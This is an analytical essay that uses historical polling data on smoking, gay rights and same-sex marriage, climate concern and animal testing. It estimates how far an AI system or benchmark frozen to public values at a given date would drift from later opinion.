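Suppose a developer in 1960 had frozen a system's care for health and dislike of coercion but let its factual beliefs update. By 1964 the system would have told smokers plainly that cigarettes cause lung cancer and, out of care for their health, advised them to quit. Its dislike of coercion would have kept it from recommending that the government outlaw cigarettes. Most Americans also seem not to have wanted a ban. In 1964 only about 30% supported a complete end to cigarette sales, though just 9% objected to outlawing sales to people under a certain age.

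The evidence on second-hand smoke would then have shown that smoking also harms other people, which would justify some restrictions under the 1960 values. A system with these values would probably have recommended smoking areas first, because they are less coercive, and total bans where smoking areas failed to protect non-smokers. Whether the values support a ban in every restaurant depends on how much weight people in 1960 gave to a stranger's health compared with a smoker's freedom, which Gallup's questions that year did not measure. A ban in all public places, including parks and pavements, is even harder to justify from these values, because smoke disperses outdoors.

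This kind of freeze would have avoided the worst error of the 1960 snapshot, but someone would have had to decide which facts to accept. In the late 1950s the American Cancer Society and the tobacco industry's research committee were giving the public opposite advice. Even a carefully chosen authority would have left gaps. In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee did not think the evidence proved that smoking causes heart disease, though half the public already believed it did.

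The official list of facts about smoking was still incomplete two decades later. In 1985, 16% of respondents to a federal survey said yes when asked whether smoking increased the risk of cataracts, a link researchers did not then make. These respondents looked misinformed, or eager to give the answer they thought the interviewer wanted, but in 2004 the Surgeon General concluded that smoking does cause cataracts. Climate beliefs mix fact and value in a similar way, so a developer would also need a trusted source on climate that could revise its conclusions.

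Nicotine use has since moved to products that nobody in 1960 could have been asked about. *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026) reports government data showing that 1 in 11 American adults smoked in 2025, a record low. Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* put cigarette smoking at 11% in July 2026, vaping at 9% and nicotine pouch use at 4%. In 2022, 61% of Americans wanted stricter rules on e-cigarettes, according to another Gallup poll reported by The Washington Times (2022).

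Care for health and dislike of coercion still apply to vaping, but they don't settle what the rules should be. Gallup (2024) notes that vaping carries fewer health risks than smoking, although 57% of Americans call e-cigarettes very harmful. Strict rules could damage vapers' health if they would otherwise smoke, but could protect it if most of them would otherwise use no nicotine. In the 2026 survey, 17% of adults under 30 vaped, and the case for restricting their vaping depends heavily on whether they would otherwise smoke or use no nicotine.

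## 1990 and 2005: gay relationships and same-sex marriage

In 1988, when the General Social Survey first included a question about same-sex marriage, 10.9% of Americans approved, according to NORC, the research organisation that runs the survey. In 2022, 71% told Gallup that the law should recognise such marriages. In 2015, the General Social Survey's director, Tom W. Smith, called the rise in support "one of the most impressive changes we've measured" in HeraldNet's *Most Americans support same-sex marriage*. Support later rose by more than ten further points.

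Gallup first asked questions about gay people in 1977 (Gallup 2019), so a 1960 freeze could not have drawn on those questions. Freezes in 1990 and 2005 would have had plenty of polls to use, but choosing among them would have been difficult because surveys taken a few months apart sometimes gave very different results.

### Two series up to 2022

In its longest series, Gallup asks whether homosexual relations between consenting adults should be legal. Its *LGBTQ+ Rights* tables put support at 43% in 1977, 33% in 1987, 48% in 1992 and 60% in early May 2003. Support fell to about 50% that July and was 52% in May 2005. It then climbed to 79% in 2021, the last reading. Gallup changed the question's wording after 2008.

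Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) lists support for same-sex marriage at 27% in 1996, 42% in 2004, 37% in August 2005 and 40% in 2009. Support first passed 50% in May 2011, reached 71% in 2022 and has since fallen to 65%.

The only marriage figure for the 1990 freeze comes from the General Social Survey, whose question differed from Gallup's. Respondents could agree or disagree that homosexual couples should have the right to marry, and about a fifth did neither. Gallup asks whether such marriages should be legally valid. In later years the two surveys found almost the same level of support, at 48% and 50% in 2012 and 56% and 55% in 2014, so comparing 1988 with 2022 is reasonable, though the gap is approximate.

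| Freeze date | View | Survey used | In favour | Against | Last reading by 2022 | Lock-in gap | Verdict flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Gay relations should be legal | Gallup, July 1988 | 35% | 56% | 79% (2021) | +44 points | Yes |
| 1990 | Same-sex couples should have the right to marry | General Social Survey, 1988 | 11% | 68% | 71% (2022, Gallup) | about +60 points | Yes |
| 2005 | Gay relations should be legal | Gallup, May 2005 | 52% | 43% | 79% (2021) | +27 points | No |
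| 2005 | Gay relations are morally acceptable | Gallup, May 2005 | 44% | 52% | 71% (2022) | +27 points | Yes |
| 2005 | Same-sex marriages should be valid | Gallup, August 2005 | 37% | 59% | 71% (2022) | +34 points | Yes |

*Trend toward acceptance is dramatic, says long-term survey* (Keen News Service, 2011) reports that 68% opposed same-sex marriage in 1988. Both 2005 figures on gay relations come from a single poll, in which a majority thought these relations should be legal and a majority also thought they were morally wrong. A benchmark that recorded the answers to only one of those questions would have misled anyone who used it to infer the answers to the other.

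A designer in 2005 would have had little reason to expect majority opinion to reverse. In May that year, Gallup's *Gay Rights Attitudes a Mixed Bag* reported that the growth in acceptance since the 1970s had "largely stalled". Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* cites a study of more than 1,000 questions that pollsters repeated between 1935 and 1990, which found that average opinion was stable on most of them. It adds that as late as 2014 some scholars thought same-sex marriage was so unlikely to arrive soon that campaigning for it might backfire.

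Storing the average position on gay relationships would have worked badly, because a chatbot tuned to it would have expressed mild disapproval, a view few people held. *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) reports that in 2010, 44% of Americans said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "always wrong" and 41% said they were "not wrong at all". Only 11% chose an answer in between.

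### 35% or 47%: the choice in 1990

A freeze on public values at the start of 1990 would have come just after a shift in Gallup's polling on whether gay relations should be legal. In July 1988, 35% said they should be and 56% said they should not. In October 1989, 47% said they should be and 36% said they should not. In these polls, support rose 12 points in fifteen months, and a clear majority against became a clear plurality in favour.

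Much of that rise probably came from a change in question order. In 1989 Gallup asked whether homosexuals should have equal rights in job opportunities before asking whether homosexual relations should be legal. 71% said yes to the jobs question. In 1988 Gallup had asked about legality without that lead-in. People who have just endorsed equal treatment at work may be reluctant to call for criminal penalties.

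Two polls from May 2019 give an idea of the size of this question-order effect. In the first half of the month, Gallup found 73% in favour of legality. In the second half, it asked after the job question and found 83%. If each poll had about a thousand respondents, the margin of error on the difference is under four points, and opinion is unlikely to have moved by ten points in a fortnight. We can use the difference to adjust the 1989 figure:

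47% − 10 points ≈ 37%

That is two points above the 1988 figure, well within sampling error. The adjustment assumes that the job question had the same effect in 1989 as it did thirty years later. Nobody seems to have tested this at the time, and the effect could have been larger or smaller when more people were undecided.

The designer would have had reason to choose the 35% from 1988, even though it was the older figure. Most of Gallup's later polls also didn't ask the job question first, so their results are comparable with the 1988 figure. People who ask a chatbot about the subject usually won't have just answered a question about employment either. One could argue that the 1989 respondents gave more considered answers because the job question had made them think about fairness. A designer who preferred the 1989 figure for that reason should compare it with the 83% from 2019, which gives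 a lock-in gap of +36 points. Comparing it with the 79% from 2021 gives +32 points but mixes a change in opinion with a change in the questionnaire.

The problem would have been easy to miss. In a 1999 report, Gallup still printed the 1989 figure in the same series as polls without the job question, such as those from 1987 and 1992, and did not mark the difference.

### How deep was the low of the 1980s?

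Gallup's figures, read as one series, show support for gay relationships being legal falling from 43% in 1977 to 33% in 1987. Gallup's 2002 review, *Homosexuality*, suggested that the cause was either the conservative climate of Ronald Reagan's presidency or publicity about AIDS, which was killing many gay men. A 1987 snapshot would then have recorded the public's values during a frightening epidemic.

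But the 1977 figure followed the job question and the 1987 figure did not. Subtracting ten points from the 1977 figure to adjust for this gives 33%, and the fall disappears. The polls that included the job question also show steady support: 43% in 1977, 45% in 1982, 44% in 1985 and 47% in 1989.

Other figures show opinion hardening, though by less. In the polls with the job question, the share who wanted gay relations to be illegal rose from 39% in 1982 to 47% in 1985, then fell to 36% in 1989. On the General Social Survey's separate question about morality, the share answering "always wrong" rose from 70% in 1973 to 75% in 1987 and 1988, according to Keen News Service. So acceptance probably reached a low during the epidemic, with opposition perhaps five to eight points above its earlier level. The timing fits AIDS and the political climate equally well as explanations.

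The rise after that low is more certain. Without the job question, support for legality rose from 35% in 1988 to 48% in 1992. A designer who waited from 1988 to 1992 would have locked in a narrow plurality for legality instead of a majority against it. Keleher and Smith, in *Explaining the Growing Support for Gay and Lesbian Equality Since 1990*, found that between 70% and 78% of Americans called same-sex relations always wrong from 1973 to 1991, but 57% did by 2004.

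### Lawrence v. Texas and the summer of 2003

Police in Texas answered a complaint about a disturbance and arrested two men for having sex at home. The men's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled in *Lawrence v. Texas* on 26 June 2003 that states could not make such conduct a crime. The decision overturned the court's 1986 ruling in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which had upheld a similar law in Georgia. The 2003 decision struck down the laws of Texas and 12 other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foes of Gay Marriage Find New Momentum*.

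Support for legality then fell from 59% in May 2003 to 49% in July, according to Gallup's *Public Shifts to More Conservative Stance on Gay Rights*. It combined two polls from each month, with about 2,000 respondents in each pair. The margin of error on the difference is about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Support for civil unions, which would give same-sex couples some of the rights of marriage, fell from 49% to 40% over the same period.

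Support for legality fell more in some groups than in others. It dropped from 58% to 35% among Black respondents and from 59% to 50% among white respondents. It fell from 40% to 27% among people who went to church every week but hardly changed among people with postgraduate education.

Gallup thought the ruling and the arguments that followed it were a likely cause, but stressed that it could not confirm this directly. Opponents warned that same-sex marriage would come next, and some people who had tolerated gay relationships may have objected to that. *Frame Spillover* (2018), a study of how the media presented gay rights, also treats the ruling as the obvious event between the polls, and notes similar declines on a range of other gay rights questions. The reaction continued into the autumn among religious people. Pew Research Center found that between July and October, opposition to same-sex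 marriage rose from 71% to 80% among highly religious Americans, and from 37% to 39% among the least religious.

But David Smith of the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organisation, said that the July results resembled those from 1999 to 2002, and suggested that the comparison with earlier 2003 polls might be misleading (GLAPN, 2003). He had a point, because the July figures were only two to four points below the 52% support for legality found in May 2002. Still, two separate polls in May 2003 found 59% and 60%, so the higher support was probably not the result of one unusual sample. Opinion may have risen briefly and then dropped back.

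The outcome of a values freeze in 2003 would have depended heavily on the month. A freeze in early May would have locked in 60% support for legal gay relationships, with a lock-in gap to 2021 of +19 points. By late July, support had fallen to 48%, which would have widened the gap to +31 points. Support did not pass 60% again until 2011, so a 2005 freeze would have captured opinion during this slump.

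### 28%, 39% or 37%: the choice in 2005

Gallup asked about same-sex marriage three times in 2005 and found 28% in favour in March, 39% in late April and 37% in August. Differences in how Gallup ran each poll may explain some of this variation, so the figures alone don't establish that support rose 11 points and then fell slightly.

Wording does not explain the difference here, because the March, April and August questions all used the phrase "marriages between homosexuals". The notes to Gallup's 2026 tables mark only the August question as using it, but it also appears in the March question as Baptist Press quoted it at the time and in the April question as Gallup printed it. Different wording probably would not have mattered much anyway. *Americans Still Oppose Gay Marriage* describes a 2006 test in which Gallup asked each half of a sample a different version and found 39% support with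 "homosexuals" and 42% with "same-sex couples", a difference within sampling error. Wording had a clearer effect on questions about jobs. In May 2005, 54% would have hired "homosexuals" as elementary school teachers, while 64% would have hired "gays and lesbians".

**Sample size** explains part of the difference. In March Gallup put this question to only 443 adults, according to The Washington Times (2005), and in April to 492. The margin of error on the difference between those polls is

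1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 443 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 492) ≈ 0.06

or six points. Allowing for weighting raises it to about seven. The 11-point difference is larger than either, so chance is unlikely to account for all of it.

The other questions in the March poll give mixed evidence about what happened. Support for a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage was 57%, the highest Gallup had found, which suggests a conservative sample or a temporary shift in opinion. But of the other 466 respondents, who chose between marriage, civil unions and neither, 20% chose marriage, almost the same as the 21% in November 2004. Gallup later treated the high figure on the amendment as a one-off. Pew Research Center (2006) also found a large swing around this time, with support for same-sex marriage falling from 39% in March 2006 to 33% four months later.

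**Preceding questions** are the remaining difference. In March and April, Gallup asked about marriage without first asking about gay rights and relations. In August it asked those questions first, as it has in its main series ever since. The earlier questions appeared to have a large effect in 2004, when support for marriage was 42% in the May poll, which included them, but 33% in March and 32% in July, without them. Moore (2004), in *Revisiting Gay Marriage vs. Civil Unions*, took the rise from March to May as a real increase, but the July figure makes this doubtful. The pattern did not recur in 2005, when support was slightly higher in April, without those questions, than in August, with them.

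A designer would have had the best reason to choose the August figure of 37%. The 2022 figure of 71% comes from the same series and was also asked after similar questions, so the two are comparable, and the lock-in gap between them is +34 points. The April poll gives a gap of +32 and the March poll +43. All three polls showed a majority against same-sex marriage, so the choice of poll matters only for a benchmark that stored the distribution of answers.

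A designer working in the first half of 2005 did not yet have the August poll and should have used the 42% from May 2004, the previous reading in the same series, which gives a gap of +29 points. Gallup's report on its spring 2005 polls already listed the two kinds of poll separately, so a designer could have told them apart.

### Criminal law, civil unions and marriage

In 1990 the main legal question was whether gay relationships should be a crime. *Bowers v. Hardwick* allowed states to punish them, and in 1988 Americans supported such laws by 56% to 35%. An AI system bound to majority opinion would have advised a legislator to keep these laws. It would also have favoured equal job opportunities for gay people, which 71% of Americans supported in 1989, but not for every job. That year 42% thought homosexuals should be hired as elementary school teachers and 48% thought they should not.

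A freeze in 1990 would have locked in firm opposition to same-sex marriage. It would probably have included no public view on civil unions, because Gallup did not ask about them until 2000, although Denmark had introduced registered partnerships for same-sex couples in 1989. A system with only the 1990 snapshot would have had to guess what the public thought of civil unions, and its guess would have been very different depending on whether it relied on the 11% who supported same-sex marriage or the 71% who supported equal job opportunities for gay people.

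By 2005 *Lawrence v. Texas* had struck down laws against gay sex, but the public remained divided. In May, 52% of respondents said gay relations should be legal, and in August 49% did. A benchmark based on the August poll would have shown no majority support for a freedom that the Constitution already protected.

Civil unions were the compromise at the time. In May 2004 Gallup asked half its sample about marriage first and the other half about civil unions first, and whether most people supported civil unions depended on the order.

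| Question order | Support for marriage | Support for civil unions |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage first | 42% | 56% |
| Civil unions first | 35% | 49% |

Moore suggests that people who had already rejected marriage felt freer to accept civil unions as an alternative. On this account, when civil unions came first, some respondents opposed them to avoid seeming to favour marriage, while some who supported them then saw less need to support marriage as well. The results of a Pew experiment in October 2003 partly fit this account. According to a guide to Pew Research Center's findings on question order, support for legal agreements with the rights of marriage was 45% when the question followed one about marriage and 37% when it did not, but the order made no significant difference to support for marriage itself.

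This effect can also create a false trend. Gallup found 40% support for civil unions in July 2003 and 54% in March 2004, but only the second poll asked about marriage first. In the May 2004 experiment, asking about marriage first raised support for civil unions by seven points, so about half of the 14-point rise may have come from the change in question order.

Moore's proposed remedy was to tell respondents in advance that both questions were coming. A benchmark designer could similarly store people's choices among all the options. When Gallup offered all three in March 2005, 20% chose marriage, 27% chose civil unions and 45% chose neither. In total, 47% favoured some form of legal recognition, but their lead over those who chose neither was well within sampling error. Other polls found more support for recognition. Baptist News Global's *Poll shows rebound in support for same-sex unions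 in U.S* (2005) reported on Pew surveys from that July in which 53% favoured civil unions, and Pew Research Center's *Majority Continues to Support Civil Unions* (2009) found a clear majority in favour.

A 2005 freeze would therefore have leaned towards civil unions and firmly opposed same-sex marriage. It would also have favoured the constitutional amendment, which the public supported by 53% to 44% in the April poll, and many states were adopting their own bans at the time. In 2015 the Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage. A chatbot still held to the 2005 values could have described the law correctly to a married same-sex couple, but it would have judged that their marriage should not be valid.

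### Britain, Ireland and Russia

Comparable figures from other countries are harder to find, especially on marriage. In 1988 the International Social Survey Programme asked people in eight countries whether homosexual couples should have the right to marry. Between 1991 and 2008 it asked instead about the morality of same-sex relations (Smith 2011, *Cross-national Differences in Attitudes towards Homosexuality*). The programme therefore has figures on marriage from close to 1990 but none from around 2005 to compare them with.

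British opinion followed a path much like the American one. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share who called same-sex relations "always wrong" rose from about half in 1983 to nearly two-thirds in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic. By 2022, about two-thirds called them "not wrong at all". A British freeze in the late 1980s would have locked in a majority view that only a small minority later held. The British rise in disapproval also makes it more likely that the smaller American rise was real.

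In Ireland, sex between men was a crime until 1993. In 2015, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage in a referendum. A referendum counts only those who turn out, so subtracting an earlier poll result from it would not give a proper lock-in gap. But it is hard to imagine anyone predicting that result from a 1990 snapshot of public values.

In Russia, the share of people who told Pew Research Center that society should accept homosexuality fell from about a fifth in 2002 to about one in seven in 2019. Russia decriminalised sex between men in 1993, but in 2013 it banned exposing minors to what the government called propaganda for "non-traditional" relationships. Some Russians may since have become less willing to tell an interviewer that they approve, so private acceptance may have fallen by less than the polls suggest. On the published figures, a Russian freeze in the early 2000s would have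 a negative lock-in gap and no verdict flip, and an AI system that reproduced the frozen distribution of opinion in 2019 would have expressed more acceptance than the Russian public did.

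## 1990 and 2005: concern about climate change

In April 1990, 30% of Americans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about global warming. In March 2026, 44% did, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Worry rose and fell several times in between, and in 2011 it was lower than in 1990. A later freeze date could therefore give a benchmark further from today's opinion on climate change, whereas on interracial marriage a later date generally gave a closer one.

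### Worry since 1989

Gallup reads out a list of environmental problems and asks how much people personally worry about each: a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. The full series (Gallup 2025) begins in May 1989, when 35% worried a great deal about global warming. The figure fell to 24% in 1997, rose to 40% in 2000, fell to 26% in 2004 and rose to 41% in 2007. It fell to 25% by 2011. It rose from 37% in 2016 to 45% in 2017, peaked at 46% in 2020 and has stayed between 39% and 44% since.

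Gallup asked about "the greenhouse effect" or global warming until 2009, then about global warming alone, and since 2015 about global warming or climate change. These changes don't explain the jump in 2017, because the last one came two years earlier.

Gallup did not ask the question in 2005, so the estimate for a freeze that year has to use the March 2004 or March 2006 reading. The table compares each reading with March 2026, when 44% worried a great deal and 66% worried at least a fair amount.

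| Freeze date | Survey used | A great deal | Lock-in gap | At least a fair amount | Lock-in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | April 1990 | 30% | +14 points | 57% | +9 points |
| 2005 | March 2004 | 26% | +18 points | 51% | +15 points |
| 2005 | March 2006 | 36% | +8 points | 62% | +4 points |
| 2011 | March 2011 | 25% | +19 points | 51% | +15 points |

Gallup's recent surveys each have a margin of error of four points, or about six for the difference between two surveys, and the gaps from 1990 and 2011 are well above that. A freeze in 2000 would have left a gap of only +4 points on the stronger measure and −6 on the weaker one, since 72% worried at least a fair amount that year.

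A designer working in 2005 had only the 2004 survey and could not have known that Gallup would describe its result as "abnormally low" two years later. Even the month of a survey could matter, as 28% of respondents worried a great deal in March 1999 and 34% did in April.

The share of Americans who worried about climate change varied much more than the majority view did. In every survey in the series, at least half worried a fair amount or more, so a benchmark that recorded only the majority view would have recorded the same view on any of these dates.

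### Threat and cause

Concern also fell around 2010 and later recovered on Gallup's other climate questions. In 1997, 25% of Americans thought global warming would seriously threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime. The share rose to 40% in 2008, dropped to 32% in 2010 and stood at 45% in 2026, so a majority has never expected such a threat. The reading closest to 2005 is 35%, from 2006, so the lock-in gap is +10 points.

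The share who blamed rising temperatures on human activity was 61% in both 2001 and 2003. It fell to a low of 50% in 2010, reached 68% in 2017 and was 64% in 2026. Belief, worry and the sense of threat all fell at about the same time, so the low probably reflected a real change in opinion. Americans were then coming out of a deep recession, which may have drawn attention away from other problems, but these figures can't establish the cause.

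A 2005 freeze could also have drawn on two questions that Gallup did ask that year. In March 2005, 54% said the effects of warming had already begun, compared with 61% in 2026. The share who thought the news exaggerated how serious warming was barely differed, at 31% in 2005 and 32% in 2026.

### What the average hides

The national share of people who attribute climate change to human causes changed by three points between 2001 and 2026, while the shares within each party moved a long way in opposite directions.

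| Blamed human activity | 2001 | 2026 | Lock-in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | +18 points |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | +6 points |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | −24 points |

The difference between Democrats and Republicans grew from 20 points to 62. In an imaginary country with equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans, the average would not have moved at all:

2001: (72 + 59 + 52) / 3 = 61

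2026: (90 + 65 + 28) / 3 = 61

In 2001 a majority in each party agreed on the cause, but by 2026 the majority view among Republicans had reversed. A benchmark that stored only the 2001 average would have hidden that agreement, and a tester who compared it with the 2026 average would conclude that it had aged very well and miss the change among Republicans.

Worry also split by party. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 the Republican figure fell to 6%, its lowest yet. As a result, both ends of the national distribution grew between 1990 and 2026. The share who worried a great deal rose by 14 points, and the share who did not worry at all rose from 16% to 23%.

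These figures don't show how many people changed their minds. Gallup interviews a new sample each year, and people change parties. A Republican who blamed human activity in 2001 may since have become an independent, which would lower the Republican figure even if no one's view had changed.

Views also vary within each party. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey from March 2026. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 39% of those under 30 said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 or over. Democrats' answers differed little by age but varied with education, as 90% of those with a postgraduate degree blamed human activity, compared with 63% of those who had not gone beyond high school. About one in five Republicans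 did so at every level of education.

The parties have so far moved apart on climate change, even though it is a question of physical fact. Nearly everyone eventually accepted another such fact, that smoking causes lung cancer.

A designer could have stored each party's answers separately in 2001, which would have let a later tester see the split develop. But the designer would still have had to decide how a chatbot should use three different figures. If it gave each user the most common answer in that user's party, it would now tell Democrats and Republicans different things about the cause of global warming.

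### Belief, worry, priority and willingness to pay

"Concern about climate change" can refer to people's beliefs about what is happening and why, their worry about the danger, the priority they give the problem relative to others, or their willingness to pay, meaning what they would give up to deal with it.

The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University published two reports on one April 2026 survey. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) covers beliefs and worry among all adults, and the second report covers priorities and policies among registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026) ranks climate change against other issues. AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, measured willingness to pay by asking about a fee on carbon.

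| Attitude | Answer | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Global warming is happening | Yale and George Mason, April 2026 | 68% |
| Belief | It is mostly human-caused | Yale and George Mason, April 2026 | 59% |
| Worry | At least somewhat worried | Yale and George Mason, April 2026 | 66% |
| Worry | Very worried | Yale and George Mason, April 2026 | 29% |
| Priority | High or very high priority for the president and Congress | Yale and George Mason, registered voters, April 2026 | 49% |
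| Priority | A very big problem for the country | Pew Research Center, April 2026 | 39% |
| Willingness to pay | Supports a carbon fee costing the household $1 a month | AP-NORC, September 2025 | 38% |

A designer could have accurately recorded either that the public mostly accepts global warming, by freezing the first row, or that most people don't support paying a dollar a month to fight it, by freezing the last.

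**Belief**, as measured by polls, depends heavily on the options offered. In March 2026, 64% blamed human activity when Gallup offered a choice between human and natural causes. Kennedy and Pula found only 48% that month, but their respondents could also say that there was no solid evidence of warming (12%) or that they were not sure (17%). The two polls differ by 16 points, while Gallup's own figure was only three points higher in 2026 than in 2001. YouGov (2026) used a third wording and found 59% in February.

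Answers about **worry** follow a similar pattern. In both Gallup's poll and the Yale and George Mason survey, 66% of respondents chose one of the top two levels of worry. But 44% told Gallup they worried "a great deal", while only 29% in the other survey said they were "very worried".

How high a priority people give climate change depends on what else is on the list. In Pew's 2026 ranking it came ninth, far behind the affordability of health care (73%) and inflation (66%). Axios (2021) reported a January 2021 Pew survey in which 38% called it a top priority for the White House and Congress, placing it 15th of 19 topics. The share was almost the same in 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions, so this isn't evidence that opinion was stable.

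People can support action on climate change without considering it a high priority. Yale and George Mason found that 11% of conservative Republicans thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress, yet 56% supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. A system that inferred policy views from the priority question would have misjudged this group's support for regulation.

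Willingness to pay can change while belief stays the same. AP-NORC told each respondent that a carbon fee would raise their household's energy costs by one of six randomly chosen amounts between $1 and $100 a month.

| Year | Climate change is happening | Supports a fee of $1 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 75% | 52% |
| 2023 | 74% | 38% |
| 2024 | 78% | 45% |
| 2025 | 73% | 38% |

Only 228 people got the $1 version in 2021, so the margin of error on the change to 2025 is about eight points, and somewhat more after weighting. The 14-point fall is still probably real. A freeze in 2021 would have stored a narrow majority for the fee, and four years later there was none. Meanwhile the belief figure had hardly moved. (The Washington Times (2019) reported 57% support for a $1 fee in 2018, but that question was about electricity bills alone.)

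The size of the fee affected support less than one might expect. In 2025, 38% supported a fee of $1 a month, and 22% supported a fee of $100. Many who rejected the $1 fee probably objected to something other than the cost, such as the government charging for carbon at all.

The University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, runs this survey with AP-NORC. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) reports that the average American would pay about $29 a month to combat climate change, the lowest inflation-adjusted amount in a decade, but that most are unwilling to pay a monthly carbon fee. Both can be true if a minority would pay a lot and many would pay nothing. A benchmark that stored the $29 average would again describe a view that few people hold. In the same poll, 62% favoured a carbon tax on companies, though companies would pass at least some of it on to customers.

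### Australia

The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, has asked Australians about global warming almost every year since 2006. Respondents choose between three statements: wait until we are sure there is a problem, take gradual steps that cost little, or begin taking steps now because the problem is "serious and pressing", even at significant cost. Lowy Institute's *Climate change* (2026) shows that support for the third statement fell from 68% in 2006 to 36% in 2012, recovered to 61% in 2019, was 60% in 2022 and fell to 49% in 2026.

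| Freeze date | Begin now, even at significant cost | Lock-in gap to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 68% | −19 points |
| 2012 | 36% | +13 points |
| 2022 | 60% | −11 points |

In Australia, whether the gap is positive or negative depends on the freeze date. A freeze in 2006 would have locked in more support for costly action than Australians have expressed in any Lowy survey since. That support has fallen from a majority to 49%, but this is too close to half to make much of, and it is still the most common of the three answers. Lowy also changed its survey method during the series, which could account for some of the movement. American worry rose by eight points over the same twenty years, so a designer could not have used one country's trend to predict the other's.

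Events probably changed some of these answers. When the 2019 figure came out, The Canberra Times suggested drought, floods and Australia's hottest summer on record as possible reasons for the rise. The recent fall is harder to interpret because government policy has changed. Lyons-Jones (2026) notes that a 2022 law commits Australia to net zero emissions by 2050 and to a 43% cut from 2005 levels by 2030. Asking to "begin" now meant something different in 2006, before that law existed. Some Australians may think the country has already begun, while others may object to the cost. Australians are evenly divided on whether reaching net zero would leave the economy better or worse off, at 38% each.

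Comparisons across many countries are available for recent years, but not for as far back as 1990. Climate Scorecard's *Australia* (2025) cites an Ipsos survey in which an average of 64% of people in 32 countries agreed that individuals who don't act now will be failing future generations. In Australia 56% agreed, so a benchmark built on the international average would have overstated Australian agreement by eight points from the start.

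### Why a level of concern goes out of date

Someone who approves of interracial marriage has no reason to approve more or less when such marriages become more common. Worry about warming is a response to a danger, and the danger can grow or shrink. A simple way to write this is

worry = believed risk × care for those at risk

Worry about climate change depends on how large people believe the risk is and how much they care about the harm. Only how much they care is a value. Freezing the level of worry would also freeze people's beliefs about the risk at that date. If a designer lets the facts update, as they might with smoking, the frozen level of worry has to change too.

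Since 1990, people have kept adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and scientists have gathered much more evidence about its effects. In 2023 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews this research, concluded that human activities had "unequivocally caused global warming". Someone who cared about their grandchildren exactly as much as they did in 1990 would have good reason to worry more in 2026. The 14-point rise in concern since 1990 may be smaller than 1990 values would have justified.

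A small lock-in gap is hard to interpret. The share of people who worried a great deal about climate change rose by only four points between 2000 and 2026, so a freeze in 2000 would have kept that share close to its 2026 level. This is reassuring only if 26 more years of emissions and research gave people no reason to worry more, and comparing percentages cannot establish that.

The right level of concern can also fall. In 1990, 58% of Americans worried a great deal about air pollution, nearly twice the share who worried a great deal about warming. UPI (2026) reports that Gallup's latest figure for air pollution is 40%, slightly below the 44% for warming. American air became much cleaner over those years, so at least part of the decline was reasonable. A system that kept the 1990 levels would still treat air pollution as a far greater worry than warming.

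Priorities can go out of date even faster. Research!America (2026) asks Americans to choose the three most serious issues facing the country. The share choosing COVID-19 fell from 52% in 2022 to 3% in 2026, which few people would call a change in values. The share choosing climate change fell from 26% in 2024 to 15% in 2026, but the list of options seems to have changed in between, so the drop may not mean much.

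Pollsters also ask people to compare what is happening with what they want. In 2026, 60% of Americans told Pew that the federal government was doing too little about climate change. Among Democrats, the share was 89% in 2018 under President Trump, 80% in 2023 under President Biden, and 87% in 2026 under Trump again. Democrats may have wanted much the same policies throughout. Freezing the answer "too little" would preserve a judgment about what one government was doing at the time, but people couldn't use it to determine whether a later government had done enough.

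Public concern can change for poor reasons. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, a clear majority of Americans said that their winter had been unusually warm, and each time the share who worried a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. One warm winter is weak evidence about the climate, so a designer who froze the 2017 figure would have locked in some reaction to that winter's weather along with the public's values.

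A designer could try to store how people's concern should respond to evidence, for example by asking how much they would give up to prevent a certain amount of harm. The system would then need a source of evidence. Most registered voters would probably accept climate scientists, since 71% trust them for information about global warming, compared with 24% who trust AI chatbots. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but not how much a household in 1990 would have paid to spare its grandchildren that warming. Gallup's question about worry does not measure that either.

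## 1990 and 2005: the treatment of animals

Medical testing on animals is one of the few practices on Gallup's yearly list of moral questions that Americans accept less than they did when the list began. In 2001, 65% called it morally acceptable, according to Gallup figures relayed by the campaign group Rise for Animals. In May 2026, 45% did, a record low, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Acceptance of wearing fur hardly changed over the same 25 years. How closely frozen values would match current ones therefore depends on which use of animals is in question.

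### Medical testing and fur since 2001

At the start of 2005, a designer could have used Gallup's May 2004 poll. Kiefer reports in *Americans Unruffled by Animal Testing* that 62% found medical testing on animals acceptable and 32% found it wrong. Acceptance was 56% in 2008, according to Faunalytics' *Gallup Values And Beliefs Survey*. Opinion was evenly split by 2023, at 48% each, and in 2025, at 47% each, according to figures relayed by NAVS, an anti-vivisection society. The lock-in gap from 2004 to 2026 is −17 points, with a margin of error of about five points.

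This is not quite a verdict flip, because the majority has gone but the opposite view has not clearly taken its place. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* describes opinion in 2026 as nearly evenly split. The Foundation for Biomedical Research also reports that support for animal research fell from 56% in 2005 to 43% in recent polling, and it had no motive to exaggerate the decline because it defends animal experiments.

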